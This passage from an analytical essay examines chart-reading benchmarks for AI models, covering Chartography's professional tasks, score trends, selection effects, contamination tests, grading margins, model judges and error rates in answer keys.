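One of the tasks concerns a riprap apron, a patch of loose rock that engineers lay where a pipe empties so that the water doesn't wash away the soil. The task is to find the minimum width of the apron at its downstream end, given a pipe 48 inches across and a flow of 73 cubic feet per second. The chart, from a US government soil conservation service, has a curve for each pipe diameter, which an engineer uses to read the length of the apron.

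An engineer would work through it like this:

1. Find the curve for a 48-inch pipe.
2. Look for a flow of 73 on the axis. The curve does not extend down that far.
3. Use the lowest value on the curve, which is a length of 26 feet. This is standard practice for flows below the plotted range.
4. Convert the diameter to feet and add it to the length.

With *D* for the diameter and *L* for the length, the width is

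*W* = *D* + *L* = 4 + 26 = 30 feet.

Answers from 29 to 31 feet are accepted. One model answered 44 because it misread the length as about 32 feet and used the wrong formula, *W* = 3*D* + *L*, which gives 12 + 32 = 44. Either mistake alone would have made the answer wrong, since the right formula with the wrong length gives 36 feet and the wrong formula with the right length gives 38.

If the apron gets longer as the flow increases, extending the curve towards smaller flows should give a length of less than 26 feet, not 32. So the model probably misread the chart as well as ignoring the rule.

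Garre and colleagues report that no model applied the rule about the lowest value. The rule has nothing to do with eyesight, so someone with perfect vision but no training in drainage could easily extend the curve too, and might even think that was more careful.

### The first results and the kinds of failure

Garre and colleagues tested 18 models from eight developers. They ran 12 of the models at both a default and a higher level of reasoning effort, for a total of 30 configurations. They ran each configuration on every task 20 times, without tools.

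OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, did best with 45.0%. The same model at its default setting came second with 39.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 35.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 34.8%. Nine configurations scored below 15%, and Mistral Large 3 scored lowest with 9.0%.

Models often missed thin or faint marks. On one Sankey diagram task, every model failed because it found the largest flow into one sector but overlooked three thinner flows next to it.

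Models also often found the right curve and then misread its position. Some placed a peak two gridlines too low or assigned a location to the neighbouring band of a contour map. On a children's growth chart, one model followed the correct curve but reported 101.5 cm, just outside the accepted range of 100 to 101 cm.

One question about a wind rose is which three directions had winds above 8.5 metres per second for the longest total time. The correct answer is south, south-southwest and west, but one model answered south, south-southwest and southwest. The southwest spoke is next to the two directions the model got right but shows almost no wind above the threshold, so the model seems to have chosen a likely-looking part of the chart without measuring the coloured segments.

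Models got some of the lowest scores on three-dimensional surface plots. Two points that look close together on a flat picture of a surface can have very different values, so a trained reader traces them back along the gridlines. Garre and colleagues found no model that did this.

Other errors involved unstated conventions, as in the riprap task. Any of these errors could spoil an otherwise correct answer. A model might choose the correct curve and formula but misread one value, then do the remaining calculations correctly. Surge AI points out that such an answer looks persuasive because most of its steps are correct.

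Garre and colleagues conclude that the failures are concentrated in visual perception and that better reading of the image, without better reasoning, would raise scores substantially. The examples make this plausible, but the paper does not count how many failures fell into each category, so "concentrated" rests on the researchers' impression of the answers they read. A more direct test would give a model the correct readings from a chart and check whether it then reaches the right answer. Telling it the convention, but not the readings, would test how much of the failure comes from not knowing the convention. The paper reports neither experiment.

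### Scores since the launch

The low scores have since risen. The table compares no-tools results, in per cent, from Surge AI's *Chartography* leaderboard with those Anthropic has published.

| Model | Surge AI's leaderboard | Anthropic's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3 | 29.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2 | 42.6, later 44.8 |
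| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 72.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.4 |

In July the best model failed more than half the time. By November, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page appeared, models from three companies were above 70%. (With software tools for cropping and measuring the image, some models had already passed 80% in July.)

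The order of the leading models is not very reliable. Fable 5.1's three scores range from 42.6% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model to 46.2% on the leaderboard, a wider gap than the one between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. The rise in scores, however, is far too large to be variation between runs.

The published scores don't show what caused the increase. The developers may have improved how their models process images or trained them on more specialist charts. Chartography's questions and answers are also public, so later models may have seen some of them in training.

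### What happens when a test keeps only hard questions

Surge AI compares scores of around 90% on familiar academic charts with scores below 50% on Chartography, and calls the gap "the boundary between impressive demos and dependable professional systems". Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5 show a similar gap. Without tools, the model scored 88.9% on CharXiv, 85.9% on ChartMuseum and 71.6% on ChartQAPro, but 36.0% on Chartography.

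Chartography scores, including the 36.0%, do not measure the share of professional charts that a model can read, because of the rule that determined which tasks the benchmark kept.

Suppose professionals write 1,000 questions and a model answers 900 correctly, scoring 90%. If the test's makers then remove 800 questions that every model answers correctly, the model gets 100 of the remaining 200 right and scores 50%, even though neither the model nor the professionals' charts have changed.

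In general, if a model gets a share *p* of all the candidate questions right and the makers remove a share *r* that every model got right, its score on what is left is

*s* = (*p* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

Turning this round gives the accuracy on all the candidates:

*p* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*.

If Garre and colleagues rejected half of the candidates as too easy, a score of 45% would mean an accuracy of 72.5% on the full set, and if they rejected nine-tenths, it would mean 94.5%. They do not report how many they rejected, so readers cannot tell which figure is closer to the true accuracy, or whether that accuracy is close to 45%.

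The same rule would make CharXiv a hard test. Mythos 5 misses about 111 of the 1,000 reasoning questions. Suppose the leading models between them miss 222, including those 111. If Wang and colleagues kept only those 222, Mythos 5 would score 50% on questions about the same academic figures on which it now scores nearly 90%. Some of the gap between scores on CharXiv and Chartography must come from harder charts and the need for professional knowledge, and some from the rule. The published scores are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

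Removing easy questions also widens the score differences between models. A second model that gets 860 of the 1,000 questions right trails the first by 4 points on the full set. On the 200 hard questions, it gets 60 right and trails by 20 points. The models stay in the same order, so the practice makes sense for a leaderboard, where questions that every model answers correctly cost money to run but don't help rank the models.

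Removing questions that models already answer correctly also makes progress over time look larger. If the makers had removed 80% of the candidate questions, and models answered all of those correctly, a rise from 45.0% to 73.4% on the test would be a rise from 89.0% to 94.7% on all the candidates.

The rule can also be unfair to the models used to apply it. Suppose three models each get 90% of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the makers run the first two and keep every question that at least one of them misses, 190 questions remain. The first two models each got 90 of these right, or 47%. The third, which had no part in the selection, should still get about 90% right.

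Real models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so the true effect must be smaller. But Garre and colleagues don't name the models they used for screening, and part of a newer model's advantage could come from its being released too late to be included.

Task selection can't explain most of the rise since July. Fable 5.1 came out in September, after the tasks were final, and scored 44.8% in Anthropic's later run. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% two months later. Neither model's results could have affected which tasks were kept, so the 29-point difference between their scores has some other cause.

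### Expert knowledge, eyesight and a small sample

CharXiv tries to avoid questions that need specialist knowledge, while Chartography deliberately includes them. Including them is right for a firm that wants to know whether a model can read charts as an engineer would. It is less helpful for finding out whether a model reasons visually, because a wrong answer can come from misreading the chart, lacking knowledge of the field, or both.

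Another task is to find the temperature at which a particular compound separates out of a magnesium alloy that is 9% aluminium. The answer is 350 °C, and anything from 330 to 370 °C is accepted. A reader has to know which line on the phase diagram marks the start of that process, then find where it crosses 9% and read off the temperature. A model that answers 430 °C scores zero, whether it chose the wrong line or misread the right one.

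Domain knowledge can also help a model. One trained on a lot of metallurgy text might, from that training, roughly estimate the temperature at which this compound forms and give an answer within a range 40 degrees wide. The question writers had to avoid questions that anyone could answer from the wording alone, but Garre and colleagues don't report running the models without the images, as Wang and colleagues did to measure guessing in CharXiv.

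Not all the tasks require estimation. Garre and colleagues sorted the answers automatically and found 51 with an acceptable range, 24 that are names, sets or rankings, and 25 that are exact numbers. They say the exact numbers are typically printed on the chart or can be derived without estimating. A model may still have to search the chart carefully for the right number, as it does in CharXiv.

The dataset's 100 tasks are too few to show much about any one profession. Healthcare has ten, so each task accounts for ten percentage points of a healthcare score. Civil and environmental engineering has four tasks, biology has two and physics has one. The dataset doesn't record chart types, so anyone who wants to know how a model does on survival curves would first have to sort the images by hand, and would find only a few.

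Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells expert-made data to companies that train AI models, and a test on which those models fall short of experts is good advertising. This calls for more caution about the company's interpretation of the scores than about the scores themselves. The tasks, charts, answers and code are public, and Anthropic's own runs came within about four points of the leaderboard for every model both organisations tested. But the authors' step-by-step explanations are not public, so an outside engineer who disagrees with an answer cannot see how the author reached it.

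### When the hard cases are the ones that matter

Surge AI could fairly reply that a hospital or an engineering firm deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know where it fails, and that a test full of easy questions would hide those failures in a high average. If a model misreads a chart used to size an apron, the apron may be too small and let the soil wash out from under a pipe, however many other charts the model has read correctly.

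This is a good argument for collecting hard cases. When every model tested fails the riprap task in the same way, an engineer learns something useful from a single question. The errors Surge AI describes are also hard to catch, because a user who checks the formula and the arithmetic will find no mistake in either.

But deciding whether to rely on a model takes the frequency of errors as well as their cost. Suppose a model fails 27% of charts like those in Chartography, about the current best, and 1% of all others. In an office where one chart in twenty is of the difficult kind, it gets

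0.05 × 27% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.3%

of its charts wrong. In an office where half of them are, the figure is 14%. To find out which applies, an office would have to take a random sample of the charts that cross its own desks, easy ones included, and have its own staff check the answers.

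## What happens when the questions or charts are changed

A model that does well on a benchmark may do much worse when someone rewrites the questions or swaps the charts. The drop has several possible causes, though researchers often take it as a sign that the first score was inflated.

Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of questions that developers are free to train on. ChartQA's training questions are about charts from the same four websites as its test questions, so a model can get a lot of practice on similar items without seeing the test. If the questions came from templates, the model may also learn to handle each template and then fail when the same question is worded differently. A more serious problem is leakage, also called contamination, in which the test questions and their answers get into the training data, usually because they are on the public web. If a model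 scores lower on a changed version of a benchmark, the new version may simply be harder, in which case the original score was fine.

Practice can be hard to distinguish from leakage. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training text of Olmo 3, a language model, contained reworded versions of 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test. The usual filters miss these versions because they look for matching strings of words. Training on such duplicates raised a model's score even on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data. These were text benchmarks, but the problem is not specific to text.

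### The CharXiv stress test

Wang and colleagues altered 174 older items from DVQA, FigureQA and ChartQA. They first wrote new questions about the same charts without following the old templates. In a second version, they kept the kinds of question but replaced the charts with similarly complex ones from research papers. They answered all the new questions by hand and kept the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers equal.

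They tested proprietary models and seven open models trained on the DVQA and ChartQA training splits on all three sets. Most of the open models did much worse on both altered versions. SPHINX V2 fell the most, from 63.2% to 28.7% on the new questions, or from 110 right answers to 50. The proprietary models scored about the same on all three sets.

The proprietary models serve as a control group. If the new questions had been much harder for every model, the proprietary models' scores should have fallen too. The new questions may still have required some skill that only the proprietary models had. But the open models had done well on the original questions without that skill, so their original scores would still have exaggerated how well they read charts.

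SPHINX V2 was tested on the same charts, so unfamiliar charts cannot explain its lower score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks' training and test questions were too alike. That could happen without leakage or any rule-breaking by the developers.

The results matter most for rankings. Many of the open models beat the proprietary ones on the original 174 questions, but on CharXiv's reasoning questions the best open model was 18 points behind GPT-4o. SPHINX V2 scored 16.1%, not far above what GPT-4o got by guessing without the charts. When only one of two models was trained on a benchmark's training split, their scores are a poor guide to which one reads charts better.

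All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are not evidence about today's open models. Small open models have since beaten GPT-4o's CharXiv score by more than 30 points.

### New questions about ChartQA's charts

In *EvoChart*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) tried something similar and found that proprietary models' scores fell too. They wrote 103 basic questions, none requiring complex reasoning, about charts from ChartQA's training split. They also built a test, EvoChart-QA, with 1,250 questions about 625 charts (650 in the abstract) from 140 websites. Its questions need no arithmetic, though some need several visual steps, such as finding the third bar to the left of the longest red one.

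The table gives accuracy in per cent. TinyChart and ChartAst are small models built specially for charts.

| Model | ChartQA | 103 new questions, ChartQA charts | EvoChart-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3 | 18.1 | 32.2 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 81.4 | 52.6 | 39.5 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 45.8 | 25.5 |
| ChartAst | 79.9 | – | 12.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models can answer many ChartQA questions without a thorough understanding of the charts. They may be right, but the comparison between the first two columns is weak because the ChartQA scores come from its ordinary test, while the 103 questions are different and use different charts. A task that is basic for a person, such as reading a point on an unlabelled line, can be harder for a model than subtracting two printed numbers.

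The prompt may also have lowered some scores. The researchers told general-purpose models to answer with a word or number and no explanation, and a similar instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on ChartQAPro by about 12 points. The paper also gives Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash identical scores, down to the decimal, on bar charts, pie charts and scatter plots. This looks like a copying error, so Gemini's figures need extra caution.

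TinyChart and GPT-4o scored the same on the new questions about ChartQA's charts, but on charts from 140 websites, TinyChart got about half as many right as GPT-4o. Both tests used new questions, so the gap probably has more to do with the charts than the questions. TinyChart seems to have learned to read charts in ChartQA's few house styles, and much of that skill did not carry over to other styles.

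EvoChart-QA is also a harder test than ChartQA, since GPT-4o scored 36 points lower on it. It requires an exact answer when the chart prints the value, whereas ChartQA allows a 5% error. ChartAst scored 67 points lower on EvoChart-QA. If GPT-4o's drop roughly measures the added difficulty, about 31 points of ChartAst's drop need another explanation.

Huang and colleagues then trained Phi-3-Vision on software-drawn charts with widely varied designs. Its score on EvoChart-QA rose from 39.5% to 54.2%, the best of any model they tested, while its ChartQA score went from 81.4% to 81.5%. So a model can get much better at reading unfamiliar charts with almost no change in its ChartQA score. However, the training questions were generated from templates covering the same kinds of retrieval as EvoChart-QA, so some of the gain may come from practice with those kinds of questions. Accuracy rose by 17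 points on questions that ask directly for one element of a chart, but by only 8 on those that take several steps.

### A held-out extension of CharXiv

CharXiv's public questions have been online for more than two years. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, has written 150 more tasks and reports scores on them separately. Its *APEX Benchmarks* page and an earlier Mercor leaderboard give these results, in per cent.

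| Model | Public CharXiv | Mercor's extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1 | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1 | 82.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 82.7 | 11.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.3 | 87.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.8 | 85.1 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.0 | 85.1 | 10.9 |

Whether leakage explains the ten-point gap depends on how Mercor made the new tasks, and Mercor says little about that beyond calling them expert-built. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains how the company runs the public questions (three times each, at maximum reasoning effort, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge). It does not say who wrote the extension, where the charts came from, or whether Mercor dropped tasks that models found easy. A Mercor job advertisement may give some idea of the process, though it does not mention CharXiv. The job pays $75 to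 $83 an hour and involves writing original computer science problems based on charts and figures, along with reference solutions, and carrying out quality checks.

The mix of questions could account for most of the gap, since only one-fifth of the public questions need reasoning. Suppose a model gets 97% of the descriptive questions right and 88% of the reasoning ones. Its public score is

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 88% = 95.2%.

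If Mercor's tasks were all reasoning questions of the same difficulty as the public ones, the model would score 88% on them, a fall of seven points even without leakage.

Leakage could produce the gap too, but it would have to be extensive. If GPT-6.1 Sol can work out 85.1% of the public answers and remembers a share *m* of the rest, then

0.851 + *m* × (1 − 0.851) = 0.960,

which makes *m* about 73%. The model would have to remember nearly three-quarters of the answers that it could not work out. Errors in the new answer key are another possibility, and about 16 extra ones among the 150 tasks would be enough.

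Mercor does not seem to match difficulty closely in its other extensions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, Claude Opus 5 scored 52.0% on the public questions and 61.0% on the extended version. Leakage cannot make a model do better on new questions, so the added ones must have been easier for it. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images from many subjects, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 87.4% to 51.0%. Given such large changes in both directions, a ten-point fall on CharXiv is not good evidence of leakage.

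Differences between models are more useful. OpenAI stopped using the coding test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test as increasingly contaminated. On Mercor's extension of that test, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.7%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's stayed at about 83%. Uneven falls like these would be expected if some models had learned more of the public answers than others, but they do not prove it.

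Every model in the table scored 8 to 12 points lower on the CharXiv extension than on the public benchmark. Such similar drops fit harder tasks better than exposure to the public answers, though they could also occur if all the models had equal exposure. The leaderboard also shows only the five highest scores, so it may leave out models with larger drops. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best public score, 96.4%, but is not in the extension's top five. If Mercor tested it, its score must have fallen by more than 11 points.

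Mercor also has a commercial interest in the gap. Its *Off-the-shelf data* page offers developers more than 50,000 expert-written tasks to train on, and low scores on new expert-written questions give developers a reason to buy them. A model trained on Mercor's multimodal tasks may also do better on the extension without having seen any of it, because it has learned how Mercor's experts write questions.

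### Telling leakage from difficulty

Testing old models on Mercor's tasks could show whether the tasks are harder. The models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024 finished training before the CharXiv questions came out, so they cannot have learned the answers. Stanford AIMS Lab has published the results of 37 older models on each of the 5,000 public questions. GPT-4o got 77.0% right and InternVL Chat V1.5 got 52.7%. InternVL's weights are public, so anyone with Mercor's tasks could run it on them. If it and other old models also scored about ten points lower on Mercor's tasks, that would mean the tasks are harder. If only the newer models scored lower, leakage would be the likelier cause of the drop.

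The question-by-question results would also let Mercor make a fairer comparison. It could pair each new task with public questions of the same type that were equally hard for the old models, then check whether current models still do better on the public ones. Finding errors in the answer keys requires a separate check by people who have not seen the stored answers. Errors in the public key could also help detect leakage, because a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably been exposed to it.

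CharXiv already has a better held-out test than Mercor's. Wang and colleagues divided their charts at random, published the answers for 1,000 of them and kept the answers for the other 1,323 private. The same people made both parts in the same way, so they should be equally hard, and the 2024 scores showed that they were. GPT-4o's scores on the public and private reasoning questions differed by no more than 0.1 points, and none of the 24 models had a gap of more than 3.3 points. If a current model scored ten points lower on the private part, harder questions could not explain the gap.

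Even if the gap is small, the public score could still be inflated. A private test shows whether a model has memorised particular answers, but the Olmo 3 experiments found that training on some of a benchmark's questions can also improve results on the held-out ones. A model trained heavily on CharXiv's 19 descriptive templates would do well on both parts, but might still do poorly on the same charts if the questions were phrased differently.

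There is some direct evidence of leakage in this field, though not for CharXiv. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) found signs of it in both open and proprietary multimodal models, more often in older benchmarks, but did not examine chart tests. The *ChartAgent* researchers suspect that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had trained on ChartBench and ChartX, since both tests were released before the models' training cutoffs. When o3 worked with software tools, it sometimes gave the right answer after the tools had returned wrong results. Leakage may not be the cause, because a model that sees the chart can correct a bad measurement. But both models also sometimes gave answers correct to a decimal place for values a person could hardly have read from the chart, which is harder to explain without leakage. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and they made a new private set of charts to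 check.

### Changing one thing at a time

A clearer design pairs each item with a second version that differs in only one respect. In the invented library chart, Brook made 41,000 loans and Cray came closest with 38,000. Suppose a program redraws the unlabelled chart with Brook's bar at 61,000 and changes nothing else in the chart or the question. The closest branch is now Dene, with 63,000, so a model that answers "Cray" both times has not responded to the change.

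*Chartographer* (2026), which is separate from Surge AI's Chartography, automates this for existing chart questions. It reconstructs the data behind a chart and writes code to redraw it, revising the code until the result is acceptable. It then changes the data that determine the answer and computes the new answer with a program. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses similar pairs for training. A model receives the chart, the plotting code, a question and the current answer, and must edit the code so that a different answer becomes correct. It must first assess whether the edit is feasible, and it may not change any other data point, label or colour.

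Pairs are most useful when researchers report them as pairs. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does this for 5,932 questions about 500 software-drawn charts, recording whether a model was right on both versions, only the original, only the edited one, or neither. The change in the overall score depends only on the middle two groups:

change in score = (right only on edited − right only on original) / number of pairs.

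A model's average score can stay the same even when it gets different questions right. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on each version, it may have been right on both versions of as few as 60, with 20 correct answers lost and 20 others gained.

The edits also have to change the chart. One edit in that study swaps the legend entries of series unrelated to the question, so it needs at least two such series. The charts for 2,494 of the 5,932 questions had fewer, so their "edited" versions were identical to the originals. If the swap made a model fail on 10% of the other 3,438 questions, averaging over all 5,932 would put that rate below 6%.

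Changing a chart's data can reveal that a model has memorized the answer, but a model that has learned the question template will still do well if the wording stays the same. To detect that, researchers have to reword the question and leave the chart unchanged, as Wang and colleagues did. Redrawing published charts with code can also remove some of what made them difficult, so it is safer to compare results on the edited chart with results on a redrawn copy of the original than with results on the original. If the answers leak, a program can change the data and compute new answers, which gives this method a lasting advantage over a fixed private test.

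## Grading rules, answer keys and error bars

The same answers can earn a model different scores under different grading rules. Many chart tests use relaxed accuracy, which counts a number as correct if

|answer − key| ≤ 0.05 × |key|

and requires any other answer to match the key exactly. When Masry and colleagues made ChartQA, they took the rule from PlotQA to allow for small errors in automatic data extraction. Most current models read the image directly, but 5% is still the usual margin. ChartQA allows it even when the chart prints the value and there is nothing to estimate.

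### Where the 5% rule fails

Under this rule, the margin depends only on the size of the correct answer. If the correct answer is the year 2019, the 5% margin is about 101 years, so any year from 1919 to 2119 counts as correct. A model asked when a line reached its peak could name almost any year on the axis and pass. Huang and colleagues point out that ChartQA's rule would treat 1995 and 2008 as a match. Their own test, EvoChart-QA, avoids this by allowing the 5% margin only for values that a reader has to estimate.

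A height of 101 cm has a similar problem, since anything from 95.95 to 106.05 cm passes. When the key is zero, only an answer of zero passes. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) avoids dividing by zero by dividing the error by the key or by 10⁻⁸, whichever is larger. But the margin around zero is then only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a model that reads 0.1 from an unlabelled axis is still marked wrong.

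In the unlabelled library chart, each pixel stands for 200 loans. The rule allows an error of almost 16 pixels for Dene's 63,000 loans, 6 pixels for Ashby's 24,000, and would allow only half a pixel for a branch with 2,000. A person would probably misjudge all three bars by about the same number of pixels.

With a 5% tolerance, the range of accepted answers depends on the unit. If the answer key says 10 °C, the range is 9.5 to 10.5 °C. If it gives the same temperature as 50 °F, the range is 47.5 to 52.5 °F, or about 8.6 to 11.4 °C.

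Subtraction can also turn two acceptable readings into a wrong answer. If a model reads Brook's 41,000 loans as 42,000 and Cray's 38,000 as 37,000, both readings are within 5%, but the difference is 5,000 instead of 3,000, which is 67% too high.

*ChartAttack* (2026) gives some idea of how often wrong answers pass under the 5% rule. Its dataset has 17,300 pairs of answers, one correct and one deliberately misleading. In 306 pairs (1.8%), the misleading answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. In another 1,311, it was between 5% and 10% away. The rate could be quite different for mistakes that models make on their own.

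### Other margins

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) allows an error of only 2% on unlabelled charts, because people's estimates in that study consistently fell within that range. For Brook's 41,000 loans, the accepted answers run from 40,180 to 41,820, so a model can no longer pass by giving the nearest gridline. But most of the mistakes PlotQA's annotators made were answers outside a 5% margin, so no single percentage describes how precisely people read charts. ChartQAPro's reviewers accepted differences of less than 1% between their own estimates, but the benchmark allows models an error of 5%.

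Changing the margin can change which system looks better. *PlotPick* (2026) compares general multimodal models with DePlot, an older chart-to-table program, at margins of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. On PlotQA's charts, every general model's score fell more than DePlot's as the margin narrowed, and how the two strongest compared with DePlot depended on using 5%. The researchers acknowledge choosing 5% after seeing the results. DePlot had also trained on PlotQA, which may be why its readings there were so exact. On ChartX's charts, eight of the nine general models beat DePlot at every margin.

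*ChartAgent* tested its system on ChartBench at six margins from 0.1% to 15%. The system came first at all of them, so the 5% rule cannot explain its lead on that benchmark.

### Partial credit in ChartQAPro

For ChartQAPro, Masry and colleagues used different rules for different kinds of answer:

- Most numbers keep the 5% margin.
- Years, multiple-choice letters and true-or-false verdicts must match exactly.
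- Text earns partial credit if the spelling is similar.
- A list earns the average score of its items.

Requiring an exact match for years such as 2019 keeps nearby wrong years from being marked correct, but other whole numbers are still graded with a margin for error. If a chart has 40 bars, a count of 38 is marked correct.

The spelling measure, called ANLS, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other and divides by the length of the longer one. For "Female" and "Females", the score is

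1 − 1/7 = 0.86.

This is a sensible way to allow for a plural or a typing error, but words with similar spellings can have opposite meanings. "Increase" and "decrease" differ in two letters out of eight, so a model that gets a trend backwards would score 0.75. For lists, the published formula compares the first item with the first, the second with the second and so on, so a model can lose marks for giving the right items in a different order.

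Researchers do not always use a benchmark's own grading rule. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning* applies the plain 5% margin to numerical answers in CharXiv, which normally uses a language model to grade answers. CharXiv scores from two papers can therefore be incomparable even if both used the same questions.

### Ranges set by experts

Garre and colleagues argue that the right margin for error depends on features of the chart such as gridline density, curve thickness and image sharpness. The table shows four of the ranges that Chartography's question writers set, alongside what the 5% rule would allow.

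| Reading | Key | Expert's range | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed (mph) | 150 | 140 to 150 | 142.5 to 157.5 |
| Girl's height (cm) | 101 | 100 to 101 | 95.95 to 106.05 |
| Width of riprap apron (feet) | 30 | 29 to 31 | 28.5 to 31.5 |
| Temperature in magnesium alloy (°C) | 350 | 330 to 370 | 332.5 to 367.5 |

The wind-speed range is lopsided. It includes 141 mph but not 151, while the 5% rule would include 151 but not 141. The answer comes from a contour map, so the location presumably lies between the 140 and 150 mph lines, and the 5% range would extend into the next band.

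On the growth chart, the 5% range is about ten times as wide as the expert's. It includes neighbouring percentile curves, so a model could follow the wrong curve and still pass. For the apron and the alloy, the two methods give similar ranges, though the expert's is slightly wider for the alloy.

Expert keys are also readings of a chart and can be uncertain too. The Chartography paper gives the growth-chart key as 101.0 cm, while Surge AI's launch post gives it as 100.5 cm. Both give the same range, 100 to 101 cm, so the discrepancy does not change any model's grade. It does affect whether the range is fair, because the range allows half a centimetre of error either way if the best reading is 100.5 cm, but a full centimetre below and none above if it is 101.0 cm.

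Garre and colleagues write that a growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to within 0.5 cm. A tolerance of 0.5 cm around 101.0 cm would include answers from 100.5 to 101.5 cm, so it would accept the model's answer of 101.5 cm, which they present as a representative failure.

One example can't show how many of the 51 tasks with ranges have this problem. A fairer way to set a range would be to have several professionals read the chart without seeing the answer key and use the spread of their answers. The Chartography paper does not report how much its reviewers' readings varied.

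### All parts right, or no credit

Chartography gives no partial credit. In 21 of its tasks, the answer has more than one range, and a model must satisfy every range. When the answer is a set of names, the model must give all of them and no others.

Suppose a task asks for five values and a model reads each one correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole task right is

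0.9⁵ = 0.59.

Under ChartQAPro's averaging rule, the same model would score 90%. Its all-or-nothing score would be closer to 90% if its errors tended to occur together, for instance because it sometimes read all five values off the wrong curve.

Garre and colleagues argue that a professional reading fails if it leaves out an important part. That is true for someone who needs all five values, but strict grading also makes small improvements look large. If a model's accuracy on each value rose from 90% to 95%, its score on the whole five-value task would rise from 59% to 77%. Some of the increase in Chartography scores since July may reflect modest gains of this kind.

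The grading software already records a verdict on each criterion, so Surge AI could publish the share of criteria met as well as the share of tasks passed. This would help distinguish models that nearly succeed from models that get everything wrong.

### Language models as judges

An exact text comparison can treat equivalent answers as different. In ChartQA, for example, it counted a disagreement when one crowd worker wrote "3$" and another wrote "3 dollars". A program can convert some common variants, as *ChartAgent* does with "seven" and 7, but it cannot cover every phrasing. Many tests therefore use a language model, called a model judge, to decide whether a response agrees with the answer key.

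Chartography uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its judge and gives it the question, the answer key and the response, but not the chart. The judge is instructed to grade the model's final answer and ignore the reasoning. A number passes if it is within the expert's range. If there is no range, it must match the key, apart from trivial rounding. A reply that the question is unanswerable fails unless the key also marks it unanswerable.

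Because the judge cannot see the chart, it cannot replace the expert's answer with its own reading or detect an error in the answer key. It also marks a correct number as right when the model reached it through two mistakes that cancelled out.

Garre and colleagues note that Gemini 3.5 Flash judged its own answers as well as those of the other models. It finished about one point ahead of Claude Fable 5. Slight leniency toward itself could explain a lead that small, although the explicit ranges leave a judge little room for it. Garre and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model judges agree well with people when the correct answer is clearly specified, but they do not report how often their own judge agreed with human graders.

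A judge's mistakes matter most when scores are high. If a model is right on a share *p* of the questions, and the judge rejects a share *f* of right answers and accepts a share *g* of wrong ones, the reported score is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*.

If a judge rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, a true score of 45% is measured as 45.2%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. A true score of 95% is measured as 93.2%. When the best models are a point or two apart near the top of a benchmark, the choice of judge could change their ranking.

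One CharXiv item shows how errors by a judge and in an answer key can combine. In the results published by Stanford AIMS Lab, none of the 37 models got credit for listing the labels in one chart's legend. The key is "simulated microlensing, 'random source, simulated CV", with a single quotation mark before "random". Reka-Flash listed the same three labels in the same order without the quotation mark, and the judge, GPT-4o, gave it no credit. The mark may be a typing error in the key or may appear in the original figure, but leaving it out doesn't mean the model misread the legend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models listed the last two labels in the opposite order, so the key may also have the order wrong.

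### How many answer keys are wrong

In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, looked for faulty questions in 33 image benchmarks, including ChartQA, ChartQAPro and CharXiv. They first ran small models, with one to ten billion parameters, and picked out the questions that every model got wrong. They then used GPT-5.2 to check each of these questions, given the image and the stored answer, and determine whether the stored answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous or the image resolution was too low.

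The table shows what they found. Some questions had more than one fault, so the last column is not the sum of the two before it.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong | Wrong key | Ambiguous | Faulty in any way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 25 | 19 | 36 (1.4%) |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 190 | 234 | 335 (17.2%) |
| CharXiv, descriptive | 4,000 | 37 | 15 | 2 | 17 (0.4%) |
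| CharXiv, reasoning | 1,000 | 69 | 17 | 10 | 23 (2.3%) |

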